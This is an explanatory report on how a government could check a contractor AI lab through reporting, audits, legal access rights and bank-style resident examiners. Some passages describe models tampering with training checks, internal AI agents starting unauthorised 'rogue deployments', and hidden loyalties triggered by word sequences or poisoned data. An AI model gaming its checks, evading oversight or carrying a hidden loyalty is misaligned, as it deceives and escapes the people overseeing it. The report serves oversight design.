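# How a government could check what a contractor AI lab does: resident officials, audits and inspections

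## What a government needs to check at a contractor AI lab

A frontier AI model is one of the largest and most capable AI systems of its day, and only a handful of companies can build one. Governments want these models for defence, intelligence work, research and administration, and mostly get them from private firms. A contractor lab is a private company that develops advanced AI for a government under a contract or similar agreement. The government depends on the lab's work but cannot easily watch it. It can read the lab's own reports, test the models it receives, send in auditors, or station officials in the lab full time, much as American examiners work inside the largest banks. Which of these is worth doing depends on what the government needs to find out.

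### How a lab makes and uses a model

A model consists mostly of its weights, the many billions of numbers that determine what it does with any input, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights start out random. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips work through an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months. The software repeatedly predicts the next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Engineers keep checkpoints so they can recover from crashes and test the model's progress.

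Reinforcement learning usually follows. A reinforcement learning environment is a practice task with an automatic scorer, such as a broken program to repair and checks that the repair must pass. The model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring approaches more likely. If the model can score well by tampering with the checks, training will reinforce the tampering too. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in a 2026 essay that many of the gravest risks begin with decisions about how to set up a training run or an environment, long before any outsider encounters the model.

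The lab may then use the model on its own premises to write code and run experiments, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it ever releases the model. The training run also produces records: job logs, data lists, code versions, saved checkpoints and test results.

At each of these points the lab knows something the government does not. It knows which runs it started and which it abandoned, what the data contained, and what the training environments rewarded. It can watch abilities appear from one checkpoint to the next. It knows which employees and automated agents use the newest model, with what permissions, and what has gone wrong so far. The government sees a released model and some documents. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators understand less about a company's systems than the company does, and that it cannot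 simply publish the missing information. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (the government) hires an agent (the lab) to act on its behalf, but the two want somewhat different things and the agent knows more. A contractor lab may share most of the government's aims, but it also wants to renew its contract, keep its secrets from rivals and finish its next model before they finish theirs.

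Hidden information is a fact that the agent (here, the lab) knows and the principal (the government) does not. The lab may discover in March that a checkpoint can break into well-defended computer networks, and the government may not hear of it until June, if at all. Hidden action is conduct by the agent that the principal cannot observe. The lab has promised that its staff will read the model's activity logs every day, but nobody outside the lab can tell whether they do.

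A government needs to check a lab's conduct, because paying by results, a common remedy for hidden action, works badly when the result that matters is a rare disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful lab has a 1 per cent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and a careless lab a 5 per cent chance. The probability of a year without a theft is then 0.99 at the careful lab and 0.95 at the careless one. One such year multiplies the odds that a lab is careful by only about 1.04, and ten in a row by about 1.5. These figures assume that somebody would notice a theft. A government that waits for results will probably learn about the lab's conduct too late to do much about it.

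### Six claims to verify

What would it look at? At least six claims seem worth verifying, and for most of them the lab holds nearly all the evidence.

1. The lab has declared every large training run. The evidence is the log of jobs on each cluster of chips, set against the number of chips the lab has. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for thirty days supplies 72 million chip-hours; if the declared work accounts for 60 million, somebody has to explain the other 12. The lab keeps the logs, but cloud providers, chip sellers and electricity suppliers hold figures of their own, which makes this claim easier to cross-check than most. The trouble is that true records can still be partial ones. This is the completeness problem: showing that nothing was left out is much harder than showing that the records supplied are true.

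2. The lab uses its models internally only as agreed. Access lists, permission settings, usage logs and the alerts from monitoring software would show it, and only the lab has them. Management may not know the answer either. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, obtained access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw written reasoning. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them hard to shut down. A breach of the agreed terms of use could therefore happen without any employee deciding on it.

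3. Thieves and spies cannot get at the weights or the lab's other secrets. An inspector would want the list of people and programs able to read the weights, the records of copying and of outbound data, and the results of staged break-ins. The lab holds these, with its cloud host. Here, unusually, the government may know something that the lab does not, because its intelligence services may be the first to find stolen weights in foreign hands. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's proposal for a federal framework, lists access to classified intelligence among the things no private company can replicate.

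4. The lab reports test results honestly. That takes more than a table of scores. It takes every run of every test, including the repeats and the disappointing ones, with the settings, the raw outputs and the identity of the checkpoint. The lab has all this, and an outsider who obtains the same checkpoint can repeat the work. Honest people can still read results differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and a good deal of other non-public data to go on. A government holding only the public version would have had a weaker basis for either view.

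5. The lab reports incidents promptly. "Promptly" counts from the moment somebody at the lab first knew, so the evidence lies in time-stamped alerts, internal messages and the memories of staff. Sometimes a victim outside holds part of it. Much turns on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's proposal would have companies report critical safety incidents involving deployed models, unauthorised access to sensitive weights among them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, goes further: according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk arising from their own internal use of models, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

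6. Nobody has trained an unauthorised behaviour or loyalty into a model. A model with a hidden loyalty would behave normally almost all the time and serve some other interest (an executive's, the company's, a foreign state's) when a particular occasion arose. The evidence would be the training data, the environments and their scoring code, the record of who changed what and who approved it, and a series of checkpoints to compare. The lab holds all of it. A guilty insider might have altered some of it, and if the fault came in with poisoned data, the lab's leaders could deny it in perfect good faith.

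### Why testing the finished model settles little

The most familiar proposal is to test a model shortly before its release. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested in July 2026 that a new standards body review models up to thirty days before release. Such tests are worth having because they can catch a dangerous ability and check some of the lab's published scores. But testers cannot learn from a finished model what other runs the lab started, who can copy the model's weights, what happened during internal deployment or which incidents went unreported. They also have to make sure that the copy they received is the one in use.

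The tests provide only weak evidence about hidden loyalties. Suppose a loyalty becomes active only when a certain sequence of ten words appears. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 such sequences, too many for a tester to find the right one by trial. Other evidence may narrow the search, and a crude loyalty might show up in ordinary use, but a clean result is still far from proof that the model has no hidden loyalty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept something close to this. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he pledges to have outside evaluators help assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models.

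The timing of checks also matters because labs use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. The delay between internal use and release matters more as those models do more of the work of building their successors. Leicht recalls that a week after the public first saw GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it was already using a better model internally to work on some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A review tied to release would have come too late to check what the lab did with that model in the meantime, and would never have happened if the lab didn't release it.

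OpenAI concedes in its proposal that evaluations triggered by deployment may leave governments without enough information about how capabilities develop. It recommends periodic outside assessments that cover highly capable internal deployments, security and internal monitoring. OpenAI is an interested party, and its proposal would leave release decisions with the developer and let it release without penalty if the government's evaluators missed their deadline. This makes the concession more persuasive, because a company arguing for its own freedom to release had little reason to play down the value of release testing.

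Periodic assessments also go out of date quickly. METR's assessment period for the four companies ended in mid-March 2026, and METR expected the situation to worsen substantially within months. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an oversight body should certify processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one moment stops being valid as the system changes.

### Reporting, testing, auditing and supervision

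Many disagreements about AI oversight come from confusing reporting, testing, audits and supervision. In reporting, the lab describes its own conduct to the government. In testing, an outsider runs the model and records what it does. An audit is a check of limited scope that compares stated claims or practices with a standard and ends in a report. Supervision is continuing oversight of one company, in which the supervisor has broad rights to information and can choose what to pursue.

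Suppose a lab has promised that a second engineer will review every change to the code that scores its models' practice tasks. Under a reporting rule, the lab states in writing that this happens. Testing the finished model shows almost nothing about whether it does. An auditor draws fifty changes from last year's records, counts how many have a second signature, and reports the result. A supervisor who works in the building may notice that the reviewers approve most changes in under a minute, ask them why, and look for problems they missed, even if no standard requires that check.

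American law so far relies mainly on reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as leaving companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Proposals for federal law tend to add testing and audits. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks for three kinds of assurance: that developers comply with set standards, that specific systems are safe, and that a lab's general safety practices are sound. Only the third assesses the company itself, and it is the closest of the three to supervision.

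A resident official or an embedded evaluator could supervise a lab from inside. A resident official is a government employee assigned full time to one company, with a standing right to see its people, systems and records. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside, non-government organisation and works inside the lab to assess it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), someone in this position can watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. The company adds that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

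ARI and Leicht disagree about which kind a government should prefer. ARI holds that the government must supply independent assurance at first, because no private market for it exists yet. Leicht thinks the government lacks the expertise, and that involving officials in the daily operations of private companies would be too intrusive even if it had that expertise. Both could be right about the present and still disagree about what to build, because a government can acquire expertise, but that would not answer Leicht's objection to intrusiveness, which is one of principle.

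As of December 2026, some American AI companies have agreed to let outside evaluators into their labs. Several of these companies had pledged to work with outside evaluators under a White House accord. No American statute appears to place government officials in the labs yet.

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent verifiers rather than send its own staff. The bill was referred to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a newer and broader proposal, was still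 an outline when its sponsors announced it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Access therefore depends on the companies' consent, and Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

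## The legal right to enter, read and question

The government's access to a lab can rest on a contract, a statute or a voluntary agreement. A lab that signs a federal contract can bind itself to open its records to the government for years, and Congress can require it to open them even without a contract. The three arrangements differ considerably in who may enter, what they may read, whom they may question and what happens if the lab refuses.

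### What a contract lets auditors see

Many negotiated federal contracts contain a standard audit-and-records clause, 52.215-2 in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing. It covers data in any form. If the price depends on the contractor's costs, the contracting officer (the official who manages the contract) may examine every record needed to verify those costs and inspect the parts of the contractor's plant used for the work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, may examine records "directly pertinent" to transactions under the contract and interview any current employee about them. These rights generally last until three years after final payment.

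Suppose a lab trains a model for the Defense Department and bills the department for its costs. Auditors can compare the chip-hours on the invoice with the cluster's job logs, which would help them check the lab's list of training runs. They would find it harder to demand the logs of the lab's commercial runs on the same chips, or the code that scores its practice tasks, because neither is clearly relevant to the bill. GAO cannot use the clause to make a contractor create records it does not ordinarily keep.

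The government may also be unable to compel a company to hand over its assessments of itself. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Defense Department subpoena for Newport News Shipbuilding's internal audits. It held that the department's auditors could subpoena cost records but not the company's appraisals of its own operations. A lab's internal safety reviews are a lot like such appraisals.

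A contractor that refuses access risks unpaid invoices, termination and a ban on future contracts. An agency's inspector general can also subpoena documents and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. These steps take time, and a government that depends on one lab's model may not want to cancel the contract.

Commercial purchases give the government weaker rights. When a lab sells access to its model as a commercial service, the government can usually judge the price by the market, so it doesn't ask for cost data and the standard clause doesn't apply. A shorter commercial clause preserves GAO's right to read directly pertinent records on larger contracts, but it doesn't allow plant inspections or, in its basic form, interviews. These limits make sense if the concern is overcharging, but a market price doesn't show who can copy the model's weights.

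"Other transaction" agreements sit outside the normal purchasing rules, and agencies use them to attract companies that dislike those rules. The parties negotiate most of the terms. For Defense Department prototype projects, Congress requires a clause on GAO access only when payments exceed $5 million. It exempts a participant that has had no other agreement allowing a government audit in the previous year, and officials can waive the requirement. OpenAI's $200 million Defense Department award of June 2025 was an agreement of this kind. The government can also use this flexibility to seek more access, since nothing in the prototype law stops it from negotiating a desk in the lab and a login to the lab's systems.

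The Energy Department's standard contract for running a national laboratory instead settles who owns the records. Nearly every record the contractor acquires or generates in performing the contract belongs to the government. The exceptions include personnel files, legal files and confidential corporate finances, and the government may inspect and copy even those. An AI contract on this model would make the training records government property as soon as they existed, and nobody would have to argue about whether a log was "pertinent". But the rule covers only work under the contract, so a lab that built its main model with private money and then adapted it for the government would still own the records of the original training run.

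### What a statute lets bank examiners demand

Bank examiners have a much wider right. Under section 481 of title 12 of the United States Code, the examiner of a national bank may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The examiner does not need to suspect wrongdoing. Section 1820(d) requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank at least once every twelve months, or every eighteen for smaller banks in good condition. Another provision lets a bank hand over legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against other people, which removes one of the stronger reasons for refusing.

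A bank that refuses examination can face enforcement orders, fines and the removal of its officers. A national bank can also lose its charter if one of its affiliates refuses examination. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison.

No comparable statute covers AI labs. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, probably comes closest. Under it, the government can inspect premises and records and take sworn testimony where it needs to do so to administer the Act. The Biden administration used the Act in 2023 to require reports on large training runs, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and it deals with industrial supply, so it would be an awkward basis for a permanent inspectorate.

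### How far the Fourth Amendment allows inspection without a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches of business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner will not let them in. They can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

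The Supreme Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" businesses. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for warrantless inspections of such businesses. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and it must need warrantless inspections to serve that interest. The law must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means it must give owners notice that inspections will happen and limit the inspections' time, place and scope.

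*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) kept the exception for closely regulated industries narrow. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and officers could arrest an operator who refused. The Court struck down the rule, five to four, because the operator had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated. It noted that it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards), and it saw nothing inherently dangerous in running a hotel.

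A court today would probably not treat AI labs as a closely regulated industry, the kind that may be open to inspection without a warrant. The state laws that now cover frontier labs mostly require disclosure, and hotels were subject to licensing and sanitary rules for far longer without becoming closely regulated. But the case that AI labs are dangerous is stronger than it is for hotels, and their newness might not rule them out. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Supreme Court observed that a test based only on the age of regulation would exempt emerging industries such as nuclear power from warrantless inspection, however hazardous they were. A court might be more willing to count AI labs as closely regulated if Congress made registration a condition of developing a frontier model, as one pending bill would.

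Even then, the *Burger* conditions would suit an audit better than supervision by a resident official. An auditor who arrives during business hours to read a listed set of logs has a defined scope. A resident official is useful largely because they are free to notice something odd and follow it up, and the Court expects the law to limit that kind of discretion.

Congress can avoid much of this problem by letting the lab object to a judge before any penalty starts. In *Patel*, the Court approved this approach and added that officers who reasonably suspect tampering may guard the records until the hearing. For a lab, the equivalent could be an order to preserve job logs and checkpoints for a few days. The government loses the element of surprise and the chance for unplanned conversations.

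A lab can consent to inspection by contract. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), the Court held that a Navy contractor who had agreed to inspection of his accounts had given up his objection to it, although the Court later vacated the judgment on other grounds. A clause the lab has signed is therefore probably a safer legal basis for a resident official's access than a statute the lab resists.

### Lies, obstruction and whistleblowers

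Criminal law helps enforce these rights. Section 1001 of title 18 makes it a crime to lie knowingly and wilfully about a material fact in a matter before a federal agency, or to hide such a fact by a trick or scheme. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Section 1516 sets the same maximum for obstructing a federal auditor with intent to deceive, if the audit concerns an organisation that receives more than $100,000 in a year under a federal contract, subcontract, grant or cooperative agreement. Section 1519 sets a maximum of twenty years for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal matter.

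These laws work better against lies than against silence. An engineer who declines to answer an embedded evaluator's question commits no crime under them. Lying to an evaluator hired by the lab may not be a crime either, unless the lie concerns a matter before the government. Section 1516 covers outsiders who audit for the United States under contract, so the government would gain some protection by hiring the evaluators itself. However, the section does not mention other transaction agreements, so a defence lawyer could argue that it does not cover them.

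Employees can report problems that inspectors did not think to ask about. Section 4712 of title 41, and a parallel law for defence contractors, forbid federal contractors from punishing employees for disclosing gross mismanagement of a contract, a breach of law related to the contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees may report to Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, a court, or the company staff responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the inspector general, and the agency can order reinstatement and back pay.

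Journalists and embedded evaluators from outside organisations are not on that list, so an engineer who confides in METR may have less protection than one who writes to a member of Congress. Intelligence contracts fall under separate and more restrictive rules. A government that wants employees to tell evaluators about problems should add evaluators to the list, which would be a small change.

### The White House accord and the testing agreements

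The White House Accord on Super Intelligence depends on the companies' word. Its signatories on 29 September 2026, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It asks companies to establish four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
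- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes the problems.

As reported, the accord's terms give no official a right to enter a lab, read a file or question anybody. The company decides what access the external auditor gets. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". It does not rule out later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as an invitation to "police yourselves" and reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

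Government staff get access to models under agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The newsletter Superintelligence reports further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on evaluation before deployment. These agreements provide access to models, so they have the same limits as any testing of a finished model. They are also voluntary, so if a company stopped supplying models, CAISI could do little except say so.

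### Enacted state laws and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state's emergency office (normally within fifteen days), and send that office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. It also protects employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law gives officials a standing right to enter a lab.

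The FRONTIER Act would create a much stronger right of access but give it to private verifiers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill with five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

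Under the bill text on Trahan's congressional website, each of these developers must hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems. This access covers internal use as well as released models. The lab may impose narrowly tailored security rules, and the verifier must describe any material limit on access in its report. The verifier sends its reports to Commerce and the lab simultaneously, at least every six months. Commerce can demand an extra assessment at any time, and Commerce and the Attorney General can both obtain the unredacted report and the supporting materials. A lab that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, and a court order.

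A government could use those powers to learn quite a lot about what happened in a training run. But the bill gives its officials no right of their own to enter a lab or question its staff, so they would see only what the verifier chose to examine and write down. This is very different from the examiner scheme that ARI favours.

The bill sets up a separate annual audit for a wider group of developers, but it is unclear whether Commerce would get the unredacted audit report. One provision gives Commerce only a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. Congress should settle this before anyone relies on the audit.

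The main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that it would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill would probably also block state schemes for licensed verifiers. California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act would instead protect the licensed verifier from almost all claims over a catastrophe and give the developer no such immunity. This protection should make verification easier to staff, but it also removes one reason for verifiers to work carefully.

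LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the science committee.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, is weaker on access. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a lab and its models. The lab could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. They would have to report an imminent risk of the listed kinds within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.

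Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves without a licence or standards, and would never let Commerce set standards. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Bullock's point seems to me the most damaging for verification, because a right of access is worth little if the lab can choose the auditor who will use it least.

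Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists embedded evaluators among five elements that federal legislation should contain. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that a federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas, a position that is hard to reconcile with the October draft.

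An older Senate proposal would have given the government's own staff more direct access to models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make the most powerful developers submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before release. The department could also ask for training data, code and weights. But developers can use a model internally before releasing it, so a test tied to release comes late for anyone worried about internal deployment.

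### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Office has a statutory power to demand access to a general-purpose model, which no American agency yet has. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can require a provider to hand over technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

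These articles do not provide for searches of premises or compulsory interviews with staff. They also apply to models on the EU market, so it is doubtful that they cover a purely internal model, and the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The useful part for a government to copy when checking its own contractor lab is the power to ask for "further information" without first proving that it relates to a bill.

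### Who can see what

| Source of access | Who may look | What they may read or test | Whom they may question | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated contract with the standard audit clause | Agency auditors and GAO; plant inspection on cost-based contracts | Cost records and records pertinent to the contract | Current employees (GAO) | Unpaid bills, termination, subpoena |
| Commercial purchase | GAO, on larger contracts | Directly pertinent records | Nobody by right | Contract remedies, subpoena |
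| Other transaction agreement | Whoever the agreement names; often GAO | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whatever the parties negotiate |
| Energy Department laboratory contract | Department officials and their designees | Nearly all records of the contract work | Depends on other contract terms | Contract remedies |
| Bank examination statutes | Government examiners | All the affairs of the bank | Officers and agents, under oath | Orders, fines, possible loss of charter, prosecution |
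| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Whatever the company allows | Whomever the company allows | No penalty |
| CAISI testing agreements | Government testers | The model | Nobody by right | No known penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | A licensed private verifier | Unredacted records and systems; officials can get the report and supporting materials | Company personnel | Up to $1 million per violation per day, court order |
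| EU AI Act | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Documentation, the model, possibly source code | No compulsory interviews | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |

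## How examiners work inside large banks

An examiner is a government official who reviews a bank's condition and management and can require changes. Three federal agencies employ most American examiners. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, oversees the holding companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, oversees nationally chartered banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and examines many state-chartered banks. All three have long overseen companies that are richer and know more than they do, and a government would be in the same position at a contractor lab.

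### Who is on the team

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest public account of examiners' daily work. Its six authors were economists and officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises most of the giant Wall Street firms. They drew on interviews with supervisors and the New York Fed's staffing records. The paper describes the system but does not assess whether it works.

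In 2014 the dedicated teams at the largest firms averaged 12 full-time staff and ranged from 8 to 21. Each team also had an average of 9 specialists in particular risks assigned to it. A senior officer leads each team and deals with the firm's chief executive and board, while a deputy runs it from day to day. Financial analysts follow earnings, capital and liquidity (the firm's ability to pay out cash when people ask for it). Other members each follow a line of business, or the firm's governance and operations.

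The OCC had a larger presence, with about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank then had roughly 260,000 employees, or about 4,000 for every examiner. No team of that size can check a bank's work directly. The Federal Reserve's strategy is to leave risk management to the bank and check that the bank does it well.

### One year of supervision

The year begins with a list of the bank's main risks. The senior officer uses it to write a supervision plan, which the bank never sees, and a committee of senior Federal Reserve officials decides the priorities. The team usually has more to check than it has time for. Suppose this year it is worried about the bank's loans on office buildings.

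Much of the work is reading and talking. The team receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, can log in to the bank's internal reporting systems, and may ask for any report the bank produces. It is most interested in papers written for the bank's executives and directors, because they show what the people making decisions knew. There is so much to read that reviewers mostly look for what has changed since the last report.

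In meetings, examiners ask open questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, because conflicting answers can be a sign of trouble. In our example, the head of property lending might say the bank revalues every building each year, while a risk manager might say it revalues a building only when the loan comes up for renewal.

The team can then look more closely informally, by requesting more data, holding more meetings and testing some individual loans, or it can open a formal examination. In a formal examination, the team sends the bank a letter asking for information, writes a memo defining the questions, tests the loans, records its conclusions, presents them at a closing meeting and delivers a written report. Other Federal Reserve staff review each stage. The informal route is quicker, and Eisenbach and colleagues found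 that teams often prefer it, but a formal examination reserves people's time.

According to staff records for 2014, formal examinations of single firms took about 13 per cent of staff time at the largest firms, the informal closer looks took 11 per cent, and large programmes covering many banks took 16 per cent. The remaining 60 per cent went on routine monitoring and other work.

Programmes that cover many banks help because a team that sees only one bank may come to think its habits are normal. The best known is the annual stress test, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how each bank would fare in the same hypothetical recession. In 2016 the wider review of banks' capital plans covered 33 firms, and the Federal Reserve could restrict dividends at any firm whose plan it rejected. Since 2020 the test results have instead helped determine how much capital each bank must hold.

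If the team concludes that the bank's property values are out of date, it will probably issue a "matter requiring attention", a written finding with a deadline. A more serious or repeated problem becomes a "matter requiring immediate attention". The bank draws up a plan, and the team checks whether the repair works and looks likely to last. This process is slow. The matters requiring attention that the New York Fed closed between 2011 and 2014 had been open for an average of 1.4 years. Another 660 were still open in November 2014, and had been for an average of 1.7 years. A bank that neglects a finding can face a formal order, fines or limits on its growth.

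Towards the end of the cycle, the team proposes a rating. The Federal Reserve traditionally used a scale from 1 (least concern) to 5, and now grades the largest firms separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. Senior officials settle the ratings of all the largest firms at the same time to keep them consistent. Bankers care a lot about the rating because a poor one can stop a bank from buying another bank. Problems the bank has not finished fixing go into the next year's plan.

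### Working inside the bank or outside it

The New York Fed's teams used to have offices in the banks they supervised. They spent about 90 per cent of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55 per cent in 2014. By then they could access the banks' systems remotely, and the New York Fed was moving them back to its own building, partly so that they would talk to each other and partly to protect their independence.

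The OCC keeps resident teams in the largest national banks. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, works mostly from its own offices. Its supervisors visit banks, meet regularly with executives and directors, and can make a bank pay an outside expert to investigate a particular question. An off-site supervisor can read much the same documents as a resident, but a resident has easier access to people, including those who would never ask for a meeting.

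### Why findings are confidential

Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,340 matters requiring attention to the largest firms in its district and 160 matters requiring immediate attention. It also took about 20 stronger measures, which were confidential too, and about 20 formal actions, most of which the Federal Reserve publishes. The public could see little more than 1 per cent of the total. The banks may not publish the rest themselves, because examination reports belong to the agency.

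Because examinations are confidential, a bank's managers can give examiners a frank list of weaknesses without also giving it to competitors, shareholders' lawyers and nervous depositors. Examiners can also write bluntly about suspicions they have not yet proved. Publishing a finding that a bank might struggle to repay its depositors could itself cause a run. Similarly, publishing a finding that an AI lab guards its weights badly would help thieves until the lab fixed the problem.

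Because supervision is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether a supervisor is being patient or timid. Legislators see the failures, but not the warnings that preceded them or how long the examiners waited. Investors lose information too. Hirtle and Kovner, two New York Fed economists who surveyed the research on supervision, conclude that disclosure informs investors, though its effect is hard to separate from the changes in supervision and regulation that came with it. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, cites work by Delis and others that found banks took less risk after public enforcement actions.

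A government that supervised AI labs could keep the content of its findings secret but publish the number of open findings at each lab, their severity and their age. This would put some pressure on both the lab and the supervisor while revealing little that would help a thief.

### Evidence that supervision changes conduct

The effects of supervision are hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so a simple comparison would make supervision seem to cause trouble. Economists have therefore looked for cases where banks got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour.

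*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the fact that each of the twelve Federal Reserve Banks pays special attention to the biggest banks in its own district. The district boundaries date from the Federal Reserve's founding, so whether a bank ranks among the biggest in its district depends partly on where it is. In 2014 the largest banking group in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion, so a group that stands out in St Louis could easily be overlooked in New York. According to supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014, banks at the top of their district received more than twice the hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict.

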